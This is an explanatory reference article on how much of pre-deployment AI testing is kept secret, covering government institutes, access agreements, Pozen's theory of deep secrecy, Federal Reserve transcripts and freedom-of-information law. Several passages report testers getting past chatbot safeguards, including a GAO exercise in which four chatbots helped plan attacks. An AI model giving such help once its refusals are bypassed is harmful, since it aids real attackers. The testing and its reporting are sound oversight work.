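# Confidentiality of pre-deployment AI evaluations and public scrutiny

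## Pre-deployment evaluations and what can be kept secret about them

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence model before its developer releases it. Testers examine what the model can do (such as breaking into a computer network or coaching a novice through dangerous chemistry), how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold against people who try to get round them. Developers, government institutes and a few independent organisations run these tests, and they publish only part of what they find.

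Suppose a government institute tests a model three weeks before its release and finds that it can carry out most of a cyberattack without human help. The institute tells the developer, which tightens a filter, decides that this is enough, and releases the model on schedule. The system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model's tests and safeguards, may include a sentence about external testing or nothing at all. Either way, outsiders cannot tell how serious the finding was or whether the new filter dealt with it. How much of this should the public be able to know, and when?

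Although the case is invented, its elements are common. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. The US Commerce Department's testing centre had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Neither total shows which model had which fault.

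### Who runs the tests, and by what right

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, relies on developers' goodwill.

Its American counterpart has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, when leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a recent executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA,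 CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign agreements with the centre, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by May 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

Voluntary access can end without a change in the law. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. UK AISI had, however, tested OpenAI's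 GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course and that American developers could again give the British early access to models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Independent organisations also evaluate models by invitation. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo's access includes some models not yet released to the public. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge.

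### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with an access agreement, the contract or memorandum under which a developer lets an evaluator test a model. The agreement sets out what the evaluator will receive and often what the evaluator may say afterwards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules of engagement among the legal protections developers can use.

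Next the developer gives the evaluator access to a model, which Charnock and colleagues sort into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system, including the ability to train it further. The version of the model matters as much as the level of access. A model ready for sale refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what it could do if someone got past those refusals. UK AISI therefore asks for a "helpful only" version alongside the one meant for release, and for the ability to turn safeguards on and off, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. CAISI also receives versions with reduced safeguards. Developers worry about whom they let in partly because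 an evaluator with bad intentions could use such a version to help with an actual attack.

Before a model arrives, UK AISI documents its methods, scoring rules and points of comparison, and drafts the report, including the form of the headline claims. It does this to save time, but the practice also bears on secrecy because it creates a written record of how the model will be judged before anyone knows the results.

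The tests come next, and the institute has arranged them in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, a second round with more manual work takes another week or two. The third tier, which involves full attacks by domain experts and sometimes trials of how much the model helps human users, can take several weeks. The institute described these tiers as its ideal, and practice has fallen short of it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the institute's timings, that is barely enough for the automated tests.

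The evaluator reports to the developer before release, and the developer may then strengthen its safeguards against the attacks that worked. The developer decides whether to do so and whether to release the model. UK AISI does not certify models, because it thinks the science is too young to say confidently that a system is safe. A bad result therefore does not by itself block a release. Finally, the results may be published in the developer's system card or in a report by the evaluator, or they may not be published at all.

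### Six separate secrets

Six things about an evaluation can be kept secret: that it took place, the criteria, the methods and test items, the results, the reasons for the decision that followed, and who had early access to the model. A good reason for keeping one of these secret often does not justify keeping another secret.

UK AISI tries to keep each test secret while it is running. It assigns code names to the main AI companies and to each pre-deployment exercise, and it divides its staff into named groups that see only what they need. A developer has an interest in this secrecy before it announces a model, but much less once the model launches and everyone knows it exists.

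Criteria are the standards for deciding which models need testing and which results count as alarming. The main example is the voluntary US framework for government review of new models. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the document, but it didn't disclose the text or the testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't released the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Protecting one company's trade secrets is a poor reason to hide criteria that apply to every company, so this secrecy needs a different justification.

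Evaluators have a reason specific to AI for keeping test items secret. Models learn from widely circulated material, and a model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability they are supposed to measure. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI withheld the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it built with CAISI, for this reason. The company still published results for about 30 models, which were right about half the time, with the best reaching roughly 67%. Evaluators also hide test items from developers. UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries, and it does not want to reveal its full methodology to them.

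By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, and members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular systems no longer appeared. UK AISI still publishes some of its findings. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without their usual safeguards, had both completed its hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes the institute as adding that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". In context, this refers to the limits of the test, not to withheld findings. The institute called its result a floor and expected the models to be capable of more than it had measured.

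The reasons for a decision can stay hidden even when the decision is known. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic withheld a version of Mythos from UK AISI without explaining why (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, published by Business Standard). An unnamed American official later offered something of an explanation, telling Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before the models went to partners. The reasons for releasing a model can also stay hidden, since a system card can list every score without explaining why the company thought the scores acceptable.

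Mythos 5.1 also illustrates the last item. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", in a description that did not name them. Their identities matter if the model is good at finding flaws in software, because an organisation with early access can repair its own systems before others know they need to repair theirs.

### How long a secret lasts and how deep it goes

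Secrecy can be temporary, ending at a date or an event such as the release of the model or the repair of a fault, or it can be permanent. One document can involve both. Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, tried to bypass the safeguards of four chatbots. The chatbots were already on the market, so this was not a pre-deployment evaluation, but the GAO faced the same problem of what to publish. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO finished its report on 16 October and the public saw it on 18 November. That delay was temporary, but the GAO left the prompts and methods that had defeated the safeguards out of the public version. It named the four products and reported that each had given usable information within 12 hours of testing, but did not identify which products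 the detailed findings were about.

People may also not know that a secret exists. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) takes up a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele made for disputes between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what the boss said there, the secret is shallow, and she can ask about it or complain. If she doesn't know the meeting happened, the secret is deep and she can do neither.

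Pozen, a legal scholar, proposed four measures for placing a government secret on a scale from deep to shallow: how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. A secret is deepest when a small group of similar officials hides the existence of the information from the public and from other officials, so that no outsider can check or influence its use. It is shallowest when ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding something relevant from them and can make a fair guess at what it is.

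The White House request about British testing moved quickly along this scale. While only a few officials and two companies knew of it, the public could not object. But those who knew worked for different organizations, and the request leaked. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, and a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The leak is roughly what Pozen's second measure predicts, since people with different employers and duties are harder to keep quiet than colleagues in one office.

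How deep a secret is depends partly on how one describes it. Anyone who follows the subject knows that UK AISI tests models before release, so the fact that it is testing something is hardly a secret, but the fact that it is testing a particular model this month, under a code name, may be a deep one. Pozen gave the example of the Second World War, when Americans could assume that their government was developing weapons but almost none could have guessed at an atomic bomb. He also argued that published rules about secrecy make the secrets kept under them shallower, because citizens who know how officials classify documents have some idea of what officials may be hiding. A testing institute could make its own secrets shallower by publishing its criteria and a list of completed tests, while keeping the results closed.

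Timing matters to Pozen because it determines what outsiders can still do. If the public learns of a covert assassination plot just after the killing, he would still call the plot a deep secret. For AI models, the critical moment is usually the release. A report published a month later cannot affect the decision to launch, though it may lead the developer to change the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers. If the developer has let anyone download the model, it mostly can't change the safeguards either.

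### Why publication is not yet accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, and they need not be legal; bad publicity counts. Under this definition, publishing an evaluation is not enough to make it accountable.

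A system card on its own provides little accountability in Bovens's sense. The developer chooses what to include, no reader is entitled to an answer to a follow-up question, and no one has to act if the contents are alarming. Bovens regarded openness as a very important precondition of accountability, because it can give a forum the information it needs, but "not enough" without a specific forum to do the scrutinising. A legislative committee could serve as that forum if it examined the card and questioned the people who wrote it.

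Even when a public body can demand answers, the person answering may not be the one who made the decision. In September 2026 Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that his institute had not had access to Anthropic's latest model. The committee could question and criticise him, but it had far less power over Anthropic, which had withheld the model, or over the White House office that had asked it to do so.

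Most AI testing is voluntary, but it can still meet Bovens's definition, because he accepted that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit. OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators could qualify on that ground. The evaluators can question the company's researchers, and OpenAI has promised public reports. It is doubtful whether OpenAI would face consequences, and for now the most likely one is embarrassment. A committee that met in private, questioned a developer about its test results and could delay the release would satisfy every element of the definition, even if nothing were published.

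## The argument for confidentiality until the work is finished

Defenders of confidential negotiations and official assessments usually argue that the participants should work in private, then publish the outcome and answer for it. George Mason, a delegate to the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution, approved of its closed sessions because they averted "mistakes and misrepresentations until the business shall have been completed". *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) quotes Mason and reports that more than 30 countries had open-government codes, all of which allowed some secrecy while officials were still making a decision. In Sweden, which has the oldest such law, citizens had no right to information about a public decision until the government had implemented it.

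The argument has four premises:

1. People speak more frankly, and give more ground, when nobody outside the room is listening.
2. If their positions become public early, opponents and lobbies can exploit them.
3. Provisional findings are often wrong, so publishing them misleads people.
4. Publishing the outcome at the end restores accountability.

Without the last of these, the argument would justify permanent secrecy just as well as temporary secrecy.

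The case for keeping negotiations confidential rests mainly on the claims about candour and exploitation. Two governments negotiating a price each have a worst offer they would accept, and either would lose money if the other learned it. Misleading early findings are hardly a concern, because a draft clause is neither true nor false. For assessments, the main reasons are candour and the danger of misleading people. An institute that measures whether a model can break into a network is not bargaining with the model, and the right answer is the same whoever hears it. But the institute's first answer may be mistaken, and an analyst who suspects this may not say so in public.

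Candour in a negotiation means being willing to give ground, whereas in an assessment it means being willing to disagree with colleagues. Some assessments also involve negotiation. UK AISI, for example, has to agree terms with a developer before it can test anything, and at that stage it has positions to protect, like any other negotiator.

### Why negotiators want closed doors

A diplomat has to satisfy the foreign officials across the table and also the people at home who must accept the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each side's constituents ratify or reject it unchanged, because any amendment would reopen the talks. Putnam used "ratify" broadly, to cover both a vote in the US Senate and the decision of trade unions to cooperate with an austerity programme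 that their government has agreed with its lenders.

He defined a side's win-set as the set of all agreements that would win enough support at home. A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. Suppose a buying country could ratify any price up to 80 and a selling country any price from 50 upwards. They can settle anywhere between 50 and 80. If the buyer's legislature now refuses to pay more than 60, the range shrinks to between 50 and 60, and the buyer gains from its legislature's stubbornness. If the legislature refuses to pay more than 45, no deal is possible.

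Publicity tends to shrink win-sets because it draws in people who had not been following the talks. Putnam thought many of them would lose little if the talks failed, which makes them harder to please. He believed this had happened during the Panama Canal negotiations, where public controversy seemed to leave both governments less room to move, and he gave it as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy. In a more extreme case, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to exchange arms for hostages, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public knew about them. A critic of secrecy could cite the same case, since a deal that fails when citizens hear of it may be one their government should not have been making.

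The theory also partly supports the claim about exploitation. A negotiator's counterparts will push him harder the more they think he could get approved at home, so he has reason to hide how far his own side would let him go. But when the limit is real and tight, he will want to advertise it. During the canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. The risk of exploitation therefore justifies hiding a government's bottom line, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the subject of the talks or the domestic rules that constrain them.

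Negotiators may also posture to impress their own side. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, built a game-theoretic model of this posturing. He accepted that open talks make it easier to hold officials to account and asked what drawbacks the openness might have. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, another theoretical paper, models two agents bargaining on behalf of principals who do not know how skilled their agents are at judging what the other side wants. When the principals can watch the whole process, the less skilled agents bargain more aggressively than they would in private, to influence what their principals think of them. They have less to gain from doing so when the principals see only the final outcome. Defenders of temporary secrecy propose a similar arrangement, keeping the process private and publishing the result.

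The conclusions of these models depend on their assumptions about the negotiator. Putnam first assumed one who has no aims of his own and wants only a deal that his constituents will like, though he later relaxed this assumption. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, challenged the theory with archival research on those talks. If leaders do have aims of their own, secrecy can serve those aims too. In a model by Malis and Smith (2021), a domestic rival cannot observe the talks between a leader and a foreign power, but can see whether a diplomatic visit takes place and may find out how large a concession went with it. This secrecy lets the leader trade a concession for the visit, and such exchanges always benefit the foreign power. Defenders of confidentiality are right that people concede more in private, but that does not mean the public would have wanted them to.

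### Why experts conform when someone is watching

Assessors are not negotiating with an opponent, so the case for giving them privacy needs a different explanation. Prat offered one by asking when an employer is worse off for seeing more of what an expert does. He distinguished between seeing the expert's action, such as which assets a fund manager holds, and seeing its consequence, such as the fund's returns.

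Prat's worked example can be illustrated with a fund manager who must buy share A or share B, each equally likely to do better. Half of all managers are good. When A will do better, a good manager always spots it, but when B will do better, even a good manager can only guess. A bad manager always guesses. Nobody, including the manager, knows whether a particular manager is good, and all managers want clients to think well of them.

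Suppose first that clients see both the purchase and the result, and expect managers to follow their own information. If A wins, a client knows that anyone who bought B is bad, because a good manager would have spotted A. The chance that someone who bought A is good rises from one in two to two in three. If B wins, the client learns nothing about either buyer. Buying A therefore never looks worse than buying B and sometimes looks better, so a manager whose information points to B will buy A anyway, contrary to what clients expect. Managers who ignore their information are right only half the time, and clients learn nothing about who is good.

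If clients see only the returns, a manager looks best by being right, so managers follow their information and are right five times in eight. The clients earn more and also learn something about the manager, because after a success the chance that he is good rises to three in five.

The result holds only if ability shows up much more in one direction than in the other. If a good manager could also spot a winning B at least three-quarters of the time, managers would have enough reason to be honest even when clients could see their purchases, and clients would benefit from seeing them. Prat's result therefore doesn't support secrecy in general, and a defender of closed assessments has to argue that the assessors in question meet its condition. They might, if analysts look clever when they find a danger and idle when they find nothing.

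Delay does not always solve the problem either. The clients in the example already see the result along with the purchase, and managers still conform. Managers would be just as tempted to conform if they expected clients to learn of their purchases a year later. Prat did find that experts are less tempted when outsiders are more likely to observe the consequences, because those who conform are then more likely to be seen to be wrong. He concluded that officials should not reveal a decision until its consequences can be seen. That may take years, as in his example of a health reform, whose provisions are public at once but whose effects develop slowly.

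A promise of secrecy is also hard to keep. Prat showed that an employer has the strongest reason to promise not to look at an expert's actions when looking afterwards would reveal the most. The employer will therefore want to break the promise once the expert has acted. Something similar happened to the officials who set American interest rates.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

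The Federal Open Market Committee consists of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. From the 1970s, its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be less secretive, most members learned that the staff had kept transcripts of nearly everything. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told a congressional committee that publishing such records would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless soon agreed to release the old transcripts, and later the new ones too, each about five years after the meeting.

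Because the change surprised the members, economists could compare how they talked when they thought their words were private with how they talked afterward. Formal votes are nearly always unanimous or close to it, so Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked at disagreement voiced in discussion. University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes disagreement on the committee as pervasive, but says the final decision has tracked the chair's preference far more closely than any other member's. Meade and Stasavage found that members were less inclined to dissent from Greenspan once they expected publication.

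They compared the committee's average behaviour before and after 1993. But the economy was changing over the same years, so members may have had less to disagree about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to remove this problem. They studied the 19 members who were serving when the change happened, over the four years on either side of it, and used software to sort what each member said into topics. They also analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present views on the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, the chairman says what he wants to do about interest rates and the others respond, with much less preparation.

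On average, the discussion of interest rates became longer and stiffer. Members spoke 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions, which suggests that they were delivering speeches instead of arguing. They also cited 45 percent more numbers. Hansen and colleagues were cautious about these averages, partly because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions.

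Their main test compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, which cancels out anything that affected everyone in the room, such as a recession. If members worry about their reputations, newcomers should react more strongly, because outsiders know less about them. Newcomers did react more strongly. In the interest-rate discussion, they cut back further on statements (by 34 percent of the earlier average) and on questions (by 52 percent), compared with colleagues who had 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system. They also kept to a narrower range of topics and were more likely to go along with Greenspan's proposal. In the prepared part of the meeting, they became better informed, citing more data and raising a wider range of topics.

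To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics other members later took up. After 1993, the topics newcomers discussed at one meeting better predicted those Greenspan discussed at the next, by roughly 2 to 12 percent depending on the measure. The researchers concluded that newcomers' better preparation had outweighed their greater caution, but did not claim that interest-rate decisions had improved.

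Neither study establishes how much dissent the committee lost. When Hansen and colleagues applied their stricter comparison to Meade and Stasavage's original measure of dissent, newcomers and veterans did not differ significantly, though the difference was in the expected direction. Their own measure of dissent also lost statistical significance when they sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40. The fall in statements and questions is the firmer result because it does not depend on sorting topics. Hansen and colleagues also cite supporting evidence from outside the Fed, reporting that Fehrler and Hughes (2018) found conformity in an experiment on committees.

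Some of the debate may have moved from the meetings into private conversations, but Greenspan's conversations with the other governors do not explain the results. Before each meeting, he used to visit them in their offices and tell them which way he was leaning. The regional presidents worked in other cities and were less likely to have such conversations, yet Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left the governors out.

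The transcripts support the claim about candour, but they make it hard to combine that claim with a promise of eventual disclosure. Members changed how they spoke even though nobody would read their words for five years. Participants who know that a full record will come out will guard their words now, and if they do not care that it will come out, it is hard to see how publishing it holds them to account.

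The Bank of England reduced the difficulty by publishing some of its deliberations and keeping the rest confidential. Its interest-rate committee met for two days a month, debating freely on the first and reading prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after an eight-year delay, and none of the first. Hansen and colleagues approved, because members would have to prepare arguments that could withstand public scrutiny, but would still be able to think aloud the day before. For an assessment, the equivalent would be to publish the findings and reasoning but keep the record of who doubted what confidential.

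### When disclosure at the end is not enough

If a government publishes a treaty only after it takes effect, citizens can blame the government but can no longer stop the treaty. A defender of confidentiality can reply that the text should be published after the talks finish but before it binds anyone, and that ratification exists for this purpose. This gives the legislature real but limited power. A third of US senators plus one can block a treaty, but they cannot rewrite a clause without reopening negotiations. Putnam quotes Lynn Martin, a congresswoman who described a similar choice over the 1986 tax reform. She had worries about the bill, but her only alternative was to let reform die.

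The reply works for treaties because constitutions require a pause between agreeing to a treaty and being bound by it. Where there is no pause, a defender has to rely on deterrence, arguing that officials behave better throughout if they know the record will come out. The newcomers at the Fed, who prepared more once they expected publication, are some evidence for this. But their example shows only that publicity made people more diligent, not whether it would stop an official who stood to gain from a bad decision.

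Officials can also put off disclosure by never declaring the work finished. They can keep calling a report a draft, and a standing programme of tests has no end date. Such disputes reach the courts, where American agencies can invoke the deliberative process privilege, which lets them withhold advice and drafts that precede a decision. It is better to fix the disclosure date in advance. The Fed's five-year delay runs from the meeting itself, whether or not the committee still faces the same economic problem. If disclosure instead depends on an event, such as the implementation of a decision, officials who dislike disclosure have a reason to delay the event.

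A deadline for disclosure helps only if outsiders know there is something to release. For more than 15 years, the Fed's transcripts were a deep secret in Pozen's sense, and most of the people quoted in them did not know the transcripts existed. Disclosure after the work is finished therefore requires a public list of what officials are withholding.

The outcome may also omit what the participants traded away. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to spend an extra 1 percent of national income to stimulate the economy. He appeared reluctant in public to the end, but according to Putnam, he privately favoured the policy and let foreign governments push him into it, which only his closest advisers suspected. American negotiators occasionally invited foreign governments to press Washington harder on oil imports. Someone reading the final agreement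 would have learned what each country had promised but would have been wrong about who wanted it.

A defender can reply that citizens need to judge the promises, and that those were public. By Putnam's account, the Bonn agreement also pleased all the participants, and they carried out nearly everything in it. This reply is more convincing for those who took part in the talks than for those who did not. Kucik and Pelc (2016), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, examined disputes at the World Trade Organization, where governments first try to settle in private. They noted evidence that privacy makes settlement more likely, but argued that it also lets the two sides make deals at other countries' expense. Publishing the settlement does little to help a country that has already lost trade because of it.

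Leaving something out does more damage to an assessment than to a treaty. A treaty binds its parties only to its final text, so a dropped clause has no force. But readers of a test report assume that it covers the important findings, and if the evaluator dropped one to keep a developer's goodwill, they will believe the model is safer than it is. The best available answer to this problem is to let someone independent of the evaluator and the developer compare the final report with an earlier record. UK AISI drafts the form of its headline claims before a model arrives, which would help because a parliamentary committee or an auditor could see which planned claims had disappeared.

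### A model test that ends on release day

We can test the whole argument on the invented case that opened this reference, in which a worrying cyberattack test led only to a tighter filter, and the launch went ahead on schedule. Suppose the government institute has promised to say nothing until release day and to publish its findings then.

Candour remains a good reason to protect the institute's internal discussions, even after release. Its analysts may disagree about whether the test was fair, and some may want to work for a developer one day. If the Fed is a guide, junior analysts would argue less knowing that transcripts with their names on them would be published, even years later. But the institute publishes its findings under its own name. It can report that the model completed most of the attack, and how confident it is of this, without saying which analyst disagreed. The evidence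 about candour doesn't support hiding the result or the standard the institute used to judge it.

The danger that a bargaining partner will exploit the institute's positions matters less, because the institute is not bargaining with the model. It may well bargain with the developer, though, over access, the wording of the report, or whether one new filter is enough. A developer that knew the institute would settle for one filter would have little reason to offer two. Secrecy about these positions matters much less once the model is released. Attackers might also use a published weakness, and that danger may last well beyond release day.

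Early findings could mislead people while the tests are still running, because slower work by experts may overturn what the first automated tests suggest. If people heard in the first week that the model could attack networks on its own, and the cause turned out to be a scoring error, the institute would have alarmed them for nothing and wronged the developer. Findings are often still provisional on release day, especially when the evaluator had less than a week, but by then the developer has already relied on them. If a result was reliable enough to help justify the launch, it is reliable enough to publish with its uncertainties stated.

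Prat's theory does not justify a longer wait before publishing test results. He thought that officials should not reveal a decision until its consequences are visible, which may take months when a model is released. But his argument concerns the expert's choice, which here is the developer's decision to launch, and the test result is the information on which the developer acts. The harm in Prat's model comes from experts who ignore information that only they can see, and publishing the test result would make it harder for a developer to do that. At most, his argument covers the company's internal debate about whether to launch.

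Disclosure at the end does not restore accountability, because the test ends and the decision takes effect at the same moment, on release day, leaving no time for anyone to object. At best, late publication pushes the developer to add safeguards afterwards, and even that is mostly impossible once people have downloaded the model. A defender of confidentiality could answer this objection by ending the test earlier and having the institute publish its findings a week or two before the launch, much as a government publishes a treaty before the legislature votes. The developer would then have to reveal an unannounced product to its competitors, and would risk a public argument about whether to launch it at all.

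## When the law treats an assessment as finished

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders contest an official's claim that an assessment is still a draft. American, EU and British laws all protect some unfinished work, but they differ on what counts as unfinished and how much harm officials must show to withhold it.

Pre-deployment evaluations fit these laws badly, because the laws are mostly written for assessments that lead to an official decision, such as a new rule. Suppose the institute in the invented case has approved its report on the cyberattack test and sent it to the developer. No official has the power to approve or refuse the model's release. The report could count as a draft, because the institute may test the model again, or as a final assessment, because it is the institute's considered view. It could also count as advice that comes before an official decision, although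 there may never be one.

### The rules an American agency actually applies

Under FOIA, a federal agency must give its records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 5 covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters" that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. This exemption includes the deliberative process privilege. The leading case on the limits of that privilege is the US Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1975).

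The National Labor Relations Board rules on claims of unfair labour practices, but only if its General Counsel first files a complaint. If he refuses, the case ends and nobody can review his decision. His office explained its decisions in memos to regional staff. The retailer Sears asked for some of these memos, arguing that they were the only source of the agency's law on certain questions. The General Counsel replied that they merely guided his staff.

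The Court reasoned that the privilege exists to protect the quality of agency decisions by keeping staff advice candid. But an explanation written after a decision cannot change that decision, so releasing it does little harm, and the public has a strong interest in the reasons the agency acted on. The Court called these reasons the agency's "working law" and held that Exemption 5 does not cover them.

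It then held that the General Counsel had to release memos explaining why he would not file a complaint, because they settled the matter. He could withhold memos ordering a complaint, because the case would continue before the Board and the memos contained his lawyers' strategy for arguing it.

A staff memo can also lose its Exemption 5 protection later, if the agency expressly adopts it as the reasoning for a final decision. The Court reasoned, in the text on FindLaw, that few employees would hold back advice for fear that the agency might accept it and the public might find out. However, the Court also held that FOIA does not require an agency to write down reasons it would not otherwise have had to record, so an official who accepts advice without recording why may leave no statement of reasons for a requester to obtain.

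For AI testing, *Sears* matters most for the criteria agencies apply. An agency that uses a threshold to decide which models to test is applying a rule, and would struggle to call that rule advice still under discussion. This point is relevant to the 2026 lawsuit over the unpublished US framework, though *Sears* does not prevent an agency from withholding a properly classified threshold under the separate national security exemption.

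### When the last draft is still a draft

In 2021 the Supreme Court considered an assessment that had changed an official decision without becoming final. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to regulate industrial cooling-water intakes, which can trap and kill aquatic animals. The law required it to consult two wildlife agencies about endangered species. According to the Department of Justice's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling*, staff at those agencies drafted opinions in 2013 concluding that the proposed rule would jeopardize protected species. The agencies' decision-makers neither approved the drafts nor sent them to the EPA, because they thought the work needed more time. After further consultation, the EPA changed its proposal, and in 2014 the wildlife agencies issued a final opinion that found no jeopardy.

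Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the 2013 drafts. It argued that the drafts were the agencies' final view of the 2013 proposal and had caused the EPA to change course. An appeals court agreed that the agencies could not withhold them, but the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. The majority held that a document is final if the agency has settled on the position in it. It said these drafts were the last documents on the 2013 proposal only because the proposal had "died on the vine". The Court looked for legal rather than practical consequences, and it treated the word "draft" on the cover as evidence but not as decisive.

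Justice Breyer, dissenting with Justice Sotomayor, thought that a draft opinion ready to go to the EPA would normally be final enough to disclose, because once the wildlife agencies find jeopardy, the EPA has only four options, whether the document is a draft or not. He wanted the lower court to decide whether these documents had reached that stage or were still drafts of a draft, which he and the majority agreed agencies could generally withhold.

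Even the majority's ruling did not necessarily protect every page. SCOTUSblog reported that the Court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the agencies could separate and release some parts. The privilege does not cover "purely factual" material, a limit that an appeals court restated in *Skelton v. United States Postal Service*, reproduced on OpenJurist. A model's test score looks factual, while an analyst's view on whether the score is worrying looks like advice. Facts and advice are harder to separate when the choice of which scores to report reveals what the analysts thought important.

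Congress had already tightened the rules in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016. An agency may now withhold a record it has discretion to release only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption. In a 2021 case brought by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the federal appeals court in Washington said that an agency must explain how releasing the particular kind of record would impede its deliberations, and that general claims about candour are not enough. Sierra Club had made its request before the 2016 Act, so the Supreme Court's ruling in its case did not test the new requirement.

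The 2016 Act also ended the deliberative process privilege for records that were at least 25 years old when someone requested them. An agency could therefore use the privilege to withhold a 2026 memo until 2051, if it could still show foreseeable harm. That limit will help historians, but it comes too late for people deciding whether to use a model.

### A European case for access before the decision

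The EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, has a different test. Under Article 4(3), an institution must refuse access to an internal document about a matter it has not yet decided if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making. After the decision, it can use this exception only for opinions written for internal deliberations and preliminary consultations, and it must still show serious harm. In both cases, an overriding public interest can require disclosure.

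In 2014 the environmental group ClientEarth asked the European Commission for documents about two possible laws, one on environmental inspections and the other on access to justice. The documents included draft impact assessments, which compare the options for a new law and their likely effects, and the opinions of the board that reviewed the drafts. The Commission refused. According to Landmark Chambers' *ClientEarth wins again*, the Commission argued that releasing the assessments at that stage would seriously undermine its decision-making, because they were still under way and would help it prepare its proposals and support its policy choices.

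The Commission's position was close to a pure argument for confidentiality until the work is finished. It wanted a general presumption that disclosure would do serious harm until it had decided what to propose, so that it would not have to show harm for each document. The EU's General Court accepted this, but ClientEarth appealed. The Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, stressed how important impact assessments were to making laws, as PILA's *CJEU rules documents used by the European Commission as a basis for* (2018) recounts. Steptoe's *European Court of Justice rules on access to documents* explains that the Court applied the principle that the public should have wider access to documents that EU institutions produce when acting as legislators.

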